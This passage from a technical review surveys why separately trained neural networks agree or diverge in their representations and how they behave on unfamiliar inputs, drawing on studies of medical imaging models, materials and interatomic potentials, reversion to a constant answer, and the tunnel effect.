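Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that arrange the same clusters of inputs in a different order. As they lengthened the output vectors, which makes the models more confident, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect score on their training data and still have unrelated representations.

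Their example from real training is weaker. They trained a network twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with only two entries per embedding. The two versions had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a canonical correlation of 0.55. In one, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. But their outputs also differed considerably, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment shows that equally good models can have different representations, but it doesn't show that models with nearly identical outputs often do. Using only two entries also crowds the ten classes into a plane, where each class has few possible neighbours.

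Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance, which compares log probabilities for nearly all outputs, including unlikely ones. If this distance is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity of the embeddings (after a suitable linear transformation) is at most 2*Mε*. The guarantee is useful only for *ε* below 1/(2*M*), or 0.25 for embeddings with two entries, but the distance between the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. The theorem does not explain the effect of width, since the data and the task were the same at every width.

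### The training objective

The task a model learns from can matter more than the individual examples. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) trained 101 models on medical images, changing one factor at a time. In one experiment, they trained small networks on the same 121,135 chest X-rays, starting from the same pretrained weights and using one of five objectives. They then compared networks that differed only in their random seed, which typically controls details such as the order of the training images. They measured how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between networks, using 2,500 X-rays of other patients. The overlap expected by chance was 0.004.

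| Objective | Training task | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label supervision | predict 13 medical findings | 0.062 |
| Masked image modelling | fill in hidden parts of an X-ray | 0.411 |
| Self-distillation | match a moving average of the network itself | 0.571 |
| Image-image contrastive | match two altered copies of an X-ray | 0.606 |
| Image-report contrastive | match an X-ray to its written report | 0.653 |

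Two networks trained on the same labels shared fewer of their neighbours than two networks with different objectives, which shared 0.091 on average. The identifiability theorem may explain this, because thirteen yes-or-no labels can fix at most 13 of the 384 directions that a small vision transformer's embedding normally has. The others can vary with the seed. Contrastive training constrains many more directions by making the network tell apart thousands of different images or reports. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because on tissue images, where the labels had only nine classes, two networks shared 0.273 of their neighbours.

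The results also weaken the case for a link between agreement and accuracy. Label supervision was the second most accurate objective and the least consistent, while image-image contrastive learning was the least accurate and the second most consistent. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 35 chest models and found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy and its agreement with the others.

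Changing the patients had less effect than changing the seed. Two image-image contrastive networks with the same seed and entirely different patients shared 0.780 of their neighbours, compared with 0.594 for two networks with the same patients and different seeds. But both groups of patients came from the same hospital's collection and had the same coverage, so the experiment does not show what happens when the range of the training data changes. The MIT group compared potentials trained on OMat24 and MPtrj, datasets that differ in range, and found a large effect.

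Among 18 public models, average neighbour overlap on chest X-rays was 0.091. Yet a linear map, fitted on 4,096 X-rays without labels, could translate one model's embeddings into another's well enough to reuse classifiers, which kept 98.7% of their original score on average over 14 findings. As with Orb V3 and UMA Small, neighbour overlap hardly reflects the useful information these models share.

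*Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, an earlier study of tissue models, found that models with the same kind of training were not always more similar. This is some evidence against an effect of the training objective. But existing models also differ in size, data and architecture, any of which could mask that effect, so the experiments that change one factor at a time are stronger evidence.

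### The test inputs

How much two models agree also depends on the images used to compare them. The 18 public models shared 0.091 of their neighbours on chest X-rays but 0.300 on images of tissue. On X-rays, agreement depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the picture than on the medical findings. In the pathology comparison, representations similarly depended strongly on the slide a sample came from and only weakly on the disease. Agreement in such cases may largely reflect how a laboratory prepared or photographed its samples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that similarity on one dataset need not carry over to another, and that the training objective is the main influence on whether it does.

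Bangachev and colleagues suggest that familiarity itself affects agreement. They treat a representation as the sum of a part that reflects an input's attributes and an error that shrinks as the model sees more examples. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a word 100 times as common as another should have about a tenth of the error. Agreement between language models and text-embedding models rose with word frequency in a pattern consistent with this rule. Common words also tend to be shorter, so frequency may not be the only cause.

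By the same reasoning, Bangachev and colleagues expect hardly any agreement on inputs far outside the training distribution. The MIT group reported the opposite for unfamiliar molecules. Bangachev and colleagues assume that different models' errors are mostly unrelated. If several models made the same error, their representations would become more similar.

### Why the data cannot fix the rest

The identifiability theorem does not cover inputs that the data distribution never produces, because its central equation holds only for inputs and outputs with positive probability under that distribution. A simple construction shows that, for any learned function, other functions fit the data equally well but differ on those inputs.

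Suppose the training examples are the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with the answers 0, 1 and 2. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* fits them, and so does

*h*(*x*) = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2),

because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At *x* = 3 the first function gives 3 and the second gives 9. At *x* = 10 they give 10 and 730. A similar term, zero on every training input, can be added to any learned function, or to any entry of an embedding. Two models can therefore have identical representations of all their training data and completely different representations of everything else.

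The functions also disagree between the training examples, giving 1.5 and 1.125 at *x* = 1.5. Even data that surround a new input do not determine its answer unless the learner assumes that the answer changes smoothly. Coverage helps because that assumption is usually right and, when it is wrong, causes smaller errors close to the data.

Three yes-or-no features allow eight inputs. If a learner has seen yes-or-no labels for six of them, there are four ways to label the other two, and each unseen input gets a "yes" in half of them. Mitchell's 1980 argument about bias implies that a learner that treats all four ways as equally good can only repeat the labels it has already seen.

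David Wolpert extended the point to all learning methods in his 1996 work on the no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible target function counts equally, all methods have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set, for standard measures of error. A neural network then does no better than guessing, and a method that does well on some targets must do correspondingly badly on others.

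The theorem assumes that every function counts equally. This condition is extreme, so the theorem does not show that learning fails in practice. If 20 points in a row are each labelled yes or no, there are 1,048,576 possible labellings. Only 21 of them consist of a run of "no" followed by a run of "yes" (either run may be empty). An equal average gives these simple patterns 0.002% of the weight, and nearly all the rest goes to labellings without any useful pattern.

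The physical world is much more orderly than that. The energy of a molecule changes smoothly as its atoms move, stays the same when the molecule rotates, and depends heavily on which atoms are close together. A learner whose assumptions match this structure can succeed on molecules it has never seen. Wolpert's result therefore allows some potentials to generalise and to be better at chemistry than others, but it implies that their success on new inputs depends on assumptions that the training examples alone cannot justify.

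Fitting the training data also cannot by itself explain why potentials agree on unfamiliar molecules. Potentials can fit the data and still disagree on those molecules, so their agreement must have another cause, such as a shared inductive bias or an obvious property like molecular size.

### Materials that are unfamiliar in name only

People can misjudge how often a new input falls outside a model's coverage, so it has to be measured. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements. They set more than 700 tasks in which the test materials contained a chemical element, or had a type of crystal symmetry, that was missing from the training data. They used three databases with 76,000 to about a million entries,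 and models ranging from collections of decision trees to graph neural networks and a language model.

Most tasks were easy. When the group removed one element at a time from the Materials Project database, the graph network ALIGNN explained more than 95% of the variance in the energies for 85% of the elements. A much simpler model based on decision trees did so for 68%. The main failures were nonmetals, particularly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

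Li and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing data that are statistically out-of-distribution in some attribute from data that are out-of-distribution in the model's representation. They mapped the embeddings onto two dimensions and estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. When they trained on the JARVIS database without its magnesium compounds, 76% of those compounds still lay in well-covered regions. When they left out the oxygen compounds instead, 87% of those compounds lay outside well-covered regions, and the model explained almost none of the variance in their energies. It explained more than 90% of the variance for the remaining oxygen compounds.

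The same method casts doubt on an earlier claim that models trained on simpler materials become able to handle materials with five or more elements as they scale up. Li and colleagues found that 92% of those more complex materials lay within the coverage of the training data, so the models were mostly filling in gaps between training examples.

This measure of coverage relies on the model's own representation. If the model placed an unfamiliar material on top of familiar ones, as happens in feature collapse, the material would appear to be covered. The two-dimensional map also distorts distances. Average error tended to fall as the density of training data rose, which suggests that the measure is informative, but individual materials often did not follow this trend.

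More training data improved predictions for materials like those in the training set but often worsened them for other materials. When ALIGNN was trained on hydrogen-free materials from the largest database and tested on compounds with hydrogen, its error rose fivefold as the training set grew from about 10,000 to a million materials. The errors were spread fairly evenly around zero with the small training set, but the model increasingly overestimated the energies as the training set grew. Longer training had a similar effect in another test, on fluorine compounds, where a tree-based model's error fell for about 20 rounds and then rose.

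Every model in the study overestimated the energies of hydrogen and fluorine compounds. Bangachev and colleagues' account of unrelated errors leaves out this possibility, that separately trained models can be wrong in the same direction on unfamiliar inputs. ALIGNN's predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true energies for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds, so they preserved much of the ranking. Representations may therefore still contain useful information about energy even when a model makes large errors on unfamiliar materials.

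### Energy surfaces that are too soft

Interatomic potentials have their own shared error. The energy of a material can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is an arrangement of atoms and the height is its energy. Stable materials sit in the valleys, and the slopes correspond to the forces on the atoms. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, found that three widely used potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, learned slopes that are too gentle.

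They simulated 1,000 compounds at a high temperature, took ten arrangements of each, and compared the predicted forces with quantum-mechanical calculations. For each compound, they fitted a straight line to the predicted forces plotted against the true ones. A slope of 1 means no systematic error. In all three models, more than 90% of the compounds had a slope below 1. For one lithium compound, CHGNet's slope was 0.86, so its predicted forces were about 86% of the true ones.

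Deng and colleagues attribute the softening to the training data, which mostly come from calculations that let a structure settle into a valley and so include few high-energy arrangements. This is probably part of the cause, but missing data could just as well have led to slopes that are too steep. All three models make the slopes too gentle, which suggests a shared bias in that direction. The potentials also underestimated the highest vibration frequencies of most of 229 materials, which depend on small movements near the bottom of a valley. MACE-MP-0 showed less softening than CHGNet after training on the same dataset, so the data alone do not determine the size of the error.

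The softening is easy to reduce. Multiplying CHGNet's energies by a single number, chosen from one high-energy arrangement of the lithium compound, raised the slope from 0.86 to 0.97. The average force error fell by only about 13%, from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å, so most of the error was not the kind that rescaling corrects. Retraining the whole model on ten arrangements reduced the error further, to 0.125 eV/Å. By contrast, a potential from Google DeepMind still showed some softening after training on 89 million structures.

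### More data and more varied data

The two-weight model from the start of the report is trained only on the input (1, 1), where the output depends only on the sum of the weights. A million noisy measurements at that input would give a very precise estimate of the sum but no information about the difference between the weights. A single measurement at (1, −1) would give an estimate of the difference. More data of the same kind therefore reduce the error on inputs the training set already covers, but extending that coverage requires more varied data. PET-MAD's strong performance with a small, deliberately varied training set is consistent with this.

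Variety in the training data helps only if it is of the right kind. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) took a version of MACE that had been trained only on crystals and adapted it to a liquid solution of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium. They made two training sets, each with up to 50 arrangements of atoms from five nanoseconds of simulation, along with their quantum-mechanical energies and forces. For the first set, they ran all the simulations with the original model. For the second, they retrained the model after each nanosecond and used the improved version for the next.

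| Arrangements used for retraining | Energy error, all from the original model | Energy error, from successively retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| 21 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 31 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

The errors are in meV per atom, measured on 22 separate test arrangements. The model without retraining had an error of 21.2. The quantum-mechanical labels were equally good in both sets, so the difference came from which arrangements each set contained. The original model's simulations produced arrangements with an unrealistically wide range of bond lengths. These were more varied in some respects than the improved models' arrangements, but they missed the ones that matter in the real liquid. In a longer simulation, the model retrained on them also produced chemical reactions that Wong and Yang regard as artefacts.

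The study covers only one liquid in detail, and both methods had almost the same force errors on the test set. Still, it clearly shows that using a model to select its own training inputs can leave gaps in the data exactly where the model is wrong. The same problem may affect the softening tests, since Deng and colleagues used CHGNet to generate the high-energy arrangements of their 1,000 compounds.

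In *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025) examined four large potentials, two of them trained on more than 100 million structures. They called a structure out-of-distribution if its forces, number of atoms or pattern of connections between nearby atoms lay more than one standard deviation from the training average. Force errors were two to ten times as large on these structures as on typical ones.

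That definition is so broad that if a property followed a bell curve, about a third of the training structures would count as out-of-distribution. One of the four models, MACE-MP, was tested on its own training data, and its errors still grew on structures with unusual forces. It therefore had difficulty with inputs that were rare in its training data, even though it had seen them. Large forces tend to produce large absolute errors, but MACE-OFF, a potential for organic molecules, also did worse on structures with unusually small forces.

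Kreiman and Krishnapriyan argue that the networks have enough capacity to handle such structures, but that the usual training makes poor use of it. They trained a network, GemNet-T, to predict both accurate quantum-mechanical results and those of an approximate method that takes much less computation. Before testing it on new molecules, they adjusted its representation using only the approximate results for those molecules. The average force error on 10,000 new molecules fell from 22.9 to 19.9 meV/Å, still well above the 12.9 for familiar ones. When they also retrained the network on accurate data for new molecules, it needed 5% of the available data to match the error on familiar molecules, compared with 50% without the adjustment.

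A harder test used a network trained only on aspirin, benzene and uracil. Its simulations of two new molecules, toluene and naphthalene, broke down even with time steps 5,000 times shorter. After the adjustment, the simulations ran stably.

These results support the claim that capacity is not the main limit, since the same network can learn the new molecules. They are weaker evidence that better training on the original data would be enough, because the fast method added approximate energies and forces for the new molecules, which the original data did not contain. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan also describe the original representations of unfamiliar molecules as poor, but they infer this from the errors and from jagged energy surfaces, and either could arise in the layers that turn a representation into a prediction.

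## How the signal from an unfamiliar input fades inside a network

Training data do not determine how a network will treat an unfamiliar input, but once training ends the weights are fixed, and researchers can trace the input through the network layer by layer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues did this with image networks in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). They proposed that the later layers pass on less of an unfamiliar input than of a familiar one, until the network gives almost the same answer to all unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported in 2016 that classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues extended this observation to other kinds of output and suggested a cause.

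### The fallback answer

They call the answer that networks fall back on the optimal constant solution. It is the single output that minimises the average training loss if the network must ignore its input:

*c*\* = argmin over *c* of (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*c*, *yᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* are the *N* training answers and *L* is the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. With squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average training answer. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the list of class frequencies, so ten equally common classes would each get a probability of 10%. Some networks predict both a value and its uncertainty, using a loss called Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Their constant solution is the overall average with a large uncertainty.

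According to Kang and colleagues, the signal from an unfamiliar input fades because trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions. Familiar inputs produce features that lie mostly along those directions, but the features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside them, so multiplying by the weights gives a smaller result. The signal shrinks over several layers until the output depends mostly on the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input.

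If *φ* is the representation that enters a layer with weight matrix *W*, the norm ratio compares the average size of the result for unfamiliar and familiar inputs:

norm ratio = E_unfamiliar ‖*Wφ*‖² / E_familiar ‖*Wφ*‖².

A second formula measures how much of *φ* lies along the directions that *W* amplifies most, its top singular vectors. If these are the columns of a matrix *V*, the share is

‖*φ*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ‖² / ‖*φ*‖².

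Kang and colleagues measured both quantities while rotating handwritten digits and adding noise to small photographs. As the images became less familiar, the norm ratio fell in the later layers, and so did the share of the representation along the top directions. They saw the same trends in a larger network, ResNet50, when they gave it sketches and artistic renditions of objects it had learned from photographs. They also calculated the networks' output with a late representation set to zero, so that only the biases remained, and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution.

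These measurements fit the proposed mechanism but do not show that the smaller signal causes the change in output. A more direct test would be to scale up an unfamiliar image's features to the usual size and see whether the output moves away from the constant.

### A worked example

This example uses a network with two layers and no activation function. The first layer multiplies each of the input's two entries by its own weight. The second multiplies each result by its own weight, sums them and adds a bias. All four weights start at 0.5. The training inputs are (*t*, 0), with *t* spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the correct answers are 5 + 4*t*.

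Gradient descent raises both weights for the first entry to 2 and sets the bias to 5, the average answer. The weights for the second entry stay at 0.5, because that entry is always zero in training. The trained network then receives two inputs of length 1, one along the familiar direction and the other almost perpendicular to it.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.995) |
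| Share along the top direction of the first layer | 1 | 0.01 |
| After the first layer | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0.498) |
| Norm ratio after the first layer | 1 | 0.07 |
| Signal at the output, before the bias | 4 | 0.65 |
| Norm ratio at the output | 1 | 0.03 |
| Output | 9 | 5.65 |

The unfamiliar input ends up with only about 3% of the familiar input's squared signal, so the output is close to the average answer of 5. The information is still present, though. The first layer turns the input (0.1, −0.995) into (0.2, −0.498), and a linear probe on that layer could recover the second entry exactly in both cases. A faint signal becomes useless only if noise or rounding obscures it, or if the later layers cannot use it.

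### How widely networks revert

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets with three loss functions. The unfamiliar data included sketches, clip art, blurred faces, skin images from other countries and new subtypes of familiar animals. They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to distinguish the training data from the test data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the constant solution.

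The networks that predicted their own uncertainty gave larger uncertainties as inputs became less familiar, as the constant solution requires. This counts against the explanation that networks simply produce smaller numbers for unfamiliar inputs.

The choice of loss can make this fallback useful. Suppose a network predicts the reward for naming each of ten classes, with +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the classes are equally common, naming one without looking at the image gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that reverts to these averages will abstain. In the experiments, networks trained this way abstained more often on less familiar images, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

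The evidence is much weaker for transformers than for image networks. The only transformer tested was DistilBERT, a small language model, on Amazon reviews from new users. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could move the average output toward the class frequencies even if the reviews were familiar.

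Kang and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this mechanism in a narrow setting. It covers networks that sort inputs into two classes, use the ReLU activation function (which replaces negative numbers with zero), have no biases in their hidden layers, and are trained with infinitesimally small steps. If a smaller network can fit the data, then training a sufficiently deep and wide one produces weight matrices that each respond almost entirely to a single direction. If an unfamiliar input's representation has little component along that direction at even one layer, the input can have only a limited effect on the output. Kang and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs behave this way.

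In a separate result for networks whose only bias is in the final layer, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If 70% of all examples are positive but only half of those closest to the boundary are, the bias is zero, although the constant solution would favour the positive class. The fallback is optimal only if the examples near the boundary are representative of the whole training set.

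Kernel theory offers another route to the same answer. For extremely wide networks trained with squared error, the average prediction for an input *x* is

E[*f*(*x*)] = Θ(*x*, *X*) Θ(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *Y*,

where *X* and *Y* are the training inputs and answers, and the kernel Θ measures how similarly two inputs depend on the weights. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, suggest that this kernel is nearly constant for small inputs in very high dimensions. If an unfamiliar input has the same similarity *c* to every training example, the prediction no longer depends on the input. If the training examples also have similarity *c* to one another and *c* + *d* to themselves, the prediction becomes

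[*cN* / (*cN* + *d*)] × average training answer,

which is close to the constant solution when *N* is large.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) similarly describes training as a series of corrections that each example makes to the predictions for similar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs receive weak or ambiguous corrections. In experiments with digits, accuracy was higher for test images that were more similar to the training images in this sense. The correction to the final bias is an exception because it applies equally to every input, which helps explain why the network retains the average answer when more specific corrections fade.

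### Overconfidence far from the data

An earlier result seems to contradict reversion to a cautious answer. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU classifier approach complete certainty. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. An input that keeps growing in the same direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, the score for class *k* is

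*fₖ*(*αx*) = *α*(*vₖ*·*x*) + *aₖ*,

where *α* is the scaling factor, and *vₖ* and *aₖ* are fixed. The gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to *α*. If two classes have equal constants and their scores differ by 0.1 at *α* = 1, the probability of the leading class is 52%. It rises to 73% at *α* = 10 and 99.995% at *α* = 100.

The network in the worked example can behave either way. Its answer to the unfamiliar input of length 1 was 5.65. Multiplying that input by 100 gives an answer of about 70, far beyond any training answer. The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar content.

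Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Exactness at Inference*. They expect networks with high-dimensional inputs and bounded or normalised outputs to approach a constant, and unnormalised networks that predict a number from a few inputs to diverge. For example, a ReLU network trained on *x*² between −3 and 3 continues roughly along the line 6*x* − 9 past *x* = 3, so at *x* = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36. Bounded outputs can still be highly confident, because a classifier's probabilities can get arbitrarily close to their limit of 1, by the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

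Size alone does not separate the two behaviours, as the confidence scores that Hein and colleagues measured on images of ordinary brightness show.

| Test images | Network trained on handwritten digits | Network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Other real images | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
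| Constant solution | about 0.1 | 0.1 |

The values are the average probabilities of the most likely class. Ordinary unfamiliar images lowered confidence, as reversion predicts, but left it far above the level of the constant solution. The adjusted noise raised confidence, although its pixels stayed within a normal range.

Scaling random noise by a modest factor was enough to produce extremely confident predictions. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. When Hein and colleagues then returned the pixels to the valid range, confidence stayed above 95% for about 99% or more of the images.

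Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, they slightly altered images of digits in the direction that most increased a network's error, a standard way of making adversarial inputs. The altered digits produced larger representations than the originals in every layer, and outputs farther from the constant solution. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alteration aligns the representation more closely with the weights. The second exception came from a network that estimated age from faces. Blurring the images made the representation smaller and moved the output toward the constant, but speckled noise had the opposite effect. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

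These exceptions suggest that the signal depends on whether an input activates directions the weights amplify, not on how unfamiliar the input is. An unfamiliar image can activate these directions by chance, as speckles might if they resemble wrinkles. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) cites earlier work linking overconfidence to the dominant directions of features and weights, which is consistent with this explanation.

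### Whether features shrink

*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) also reports that unfamiliar inputs stay close together in a network's representation, gathering near a single point. In a network trained on high-quality faces, images without faces were closest to that point, low-quality faces were farther away and high-quality faces were farthest. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, call it a common observation that the features of familiar inputs lie farther from the origin than those of unfamiliar inputs. They attribute this to training, which pushes the clusters for different classes outward and apart.

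Larger, more recent image models are less consistent. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined publicly available models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes tended to have larger features than familiar photographs, while noise and plain-coloured images often had small features. Müller and Hein argue that earlier reports of shrinking features came mostly from simple, heavily over-trained networks.

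Müller and Hein's result rules out a small feature norm as a general sign of unfamiliarity, but it does not directly contradict the findings on the norm ratio. They measured the size of the features *φ* that enter the final layer, while Kang and colleagues measured the size of *Wφ*, the features multiplied by the weights. In the worked example, tripling the unfamiliar input would make it three times as long as the familiar one, but its signal at the output would still be only 1.95, compared with 4 for the familiar input. Müller and Hein also tested a different kind of shift, using objects from new classes, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the appearance or subtype of objects from known classes.

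### Whether normalisation restores the signal

Many networks rescale their representations between layers, which might be expected to prevent fading. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean *μ* of a representation's entries and divides by their standard deviation *σ*:

*z*′ⱼ = (*zⱼ* − *μ*) / *σ*.

This gives every representation about the same size, but it does not make the representation point in a direction the next layer amplifies. In the worked example, enlarging the unfamiliar input's representation after the first layer until it is as long as the familiar one raises the signal at the output from 0.65 to 2.42, and the answer from 5.65 to 7.42. Rescaling restores some of the signal, but most of the representation still lies along the weaker direction.

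Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and no normalisation, using rotated digits and noisy photographs. Batch normalisation is especially unlikely to reverse the fading because, after training, it normally applies the same stored scaling factors to every input, however weak the signal.

Ziomek and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks, a single layer of layer normalisation keeps the average prediction bounded however large the input becomes. Without one, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. The average is over random starting weights, and the bound may be loose.

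A network's predictions can stay bounded without collapsing to the constant solution. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from their physical and chemical features, then tested them on proteins with a larger surface area than any in training. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance, and networks without it explained 31%. Giving every protein the same answer would have explained none. In this case, normalisation prevented extreme errors while still letting useful information about the unfamiliar proteins reach the output.

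### Tests on language models

Large language models also show fallback behaviour, but their default depends on the answers to unfamiliar training questions as well as on the average training answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. In one version of the data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, only the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, and the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first version approached an even spread, and those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C.

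The best constant prediction for all the second model's training data would still give A and D some probability, because they were often correct for familiar questions. The model instead learned a default specifically for unfamiliar questions. Fading could produce this result if unfamiliar questions give a weak signal during fine-tuning too, so that training on them mainly adjusts the default. Alternatively, the model might carry a clear signal that a question is unfamiliar and use it to choose the default. The study measured only outputs, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. Llama 2's layers have no bias terms, so any constant part of its answer must come from something else, such as a component that its hidden states share across prompts.

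*EigenTrack* (2025) compared how hidden states vary over a stretch of text with the variation expected from random noise, both in language models and in models that combine language and images. On factual and familiar text, the states varied strongly along a few directions. During hallucinations and on unfamiliar text, their variation was closer to random noise. Layer normalisation controls the size of the states, so this result, like the sparsity that Jin and colleagues measured, is about their structure rather than their size.

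### What fading could explain about unfamiliar molecules

A fading signal could explain why separately trained models give similar, uninformative outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Models trained on the same answers with the same loss have the same optimal constant output, even if their architectures differ. If unfamiliar inputs leave little signal in every model, all their outputs will be close to that constant.

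For interatomic potentials, the constant could be a fixed energy for each element. Subtracting a linear fit to the element counts, as the MIT group did, would remove it from the predictions. If the signal had faded completely, almost nothing would remain, and the adjusted predictions would vary much less between molecules than the true adjusted energies. If the adjusted predictions were wrong but varied as much as the true values, the errors could not be explained by the network reverting to a constant.

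The softened forces that Deng and colleagues found are consistent with partial reversion to the best constant prediction. The average force is about zero, so predicted forces that are too small are closer to that constant. But the shortage of high-energy structures in the training data could cause the same error without any fading of the signal.

Fading does not by itself explain why the potentials' representations agree. The alignment scores do not change when every embedding shrinks by the same factor or shifts by the same constant, so two models can each give almost the same embedding for every molecule and still arrange the molecules in unrelated ways. Agreement would rise only if the surviving signal were something the models share, such as molecular size.

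The MIT group's intrinsic dimension of about 10 is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the account, in which each layer responds to almost a single direction. Milder fading is still possible, because uniform shrinkage does not change intrinsic dimension. But the account does not predict ten dimensions or explain why models with similar architectures group together. Those findings depend on which parts of an unfamiliar input survive, while fading mainly explains why the total signal is weak.

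## How training discards information the task does not need

The features a network learned to use largely determine which information it keeps about an unfamiliar input. Suppose a classifier is trained only on colour photographs of objects. A unit that detected photographs would output the same value, say 1, for every training image. If the next layer multiplied this value by 0.3, the result would always be 0.3, the same as adding a fixed bias of 0.3. The classifier can therefore work equally well without encoding "photograph", as long as all its inputs are photographs.

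A classifier trained only on photographs of dogs and cats need not encode that its inputs are photographs. This omission matters when it is given other kinds of images. Its representation of a chest X-ray may contain nothing that marks the image as a different kind of picture, though ignoring the difference could help it classify a drawing of a cat. The classifier also need not encode features that vary in training but have no bearing on the labels, such as whether a dog is sitting or standing. Leaving out posture does no harm until someone uses the embeddings to sort dogs by it.

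A network can still carry features it does not need. In the two-layer example of fading, the unused weights stayed at 0.5, but weight decay would gradually shrink them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each training step shrinks an unused weight by 0.005%, so a weight of 0.5 falls to about 0.18 after 20,000 steps. How much information a real network loses has to be measured.

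### The tunnel effect

In an early study, *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a fully connected network (MLP) and two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The training data were small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which have ten classes each, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. They then trained a linear probe on every layer and found the layer where the probe's accuracy reached 95% of the network's final accuracy.

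| Network | Number of layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | layer 4 | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | layer 7 | layer 8 | layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | layer 20 | layer 29 | layer 17 |

The remaining layers, which Masarczyk and colleagues call the tunnel, add little accuracy but compress the representation. To measure this compression, they counted the directions with at least a thousandth of the variance of the highest-variance direction, which is a form of effective rank. This count fell to about the number of classes in the tunnels of the MLP and VGG-19. In VGG-19, it fell within the first 75 training steps.

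Masarczyk and colleagues also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and probed them on ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these unfamiliar classes usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank through the tunnel. It fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. This would be expected if the later layers keep mainly what distinguishes the training classes.

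Information about new classes became harder for the probes to read, but some of it may have survived in directions with little variance. The rank excludes directions with less than a thousandth of the largest variance, but a direction just below that cutoff still has about 3% of the largest standard deviation. A linear probe could in principle use such a direction, but it would need very large weights.

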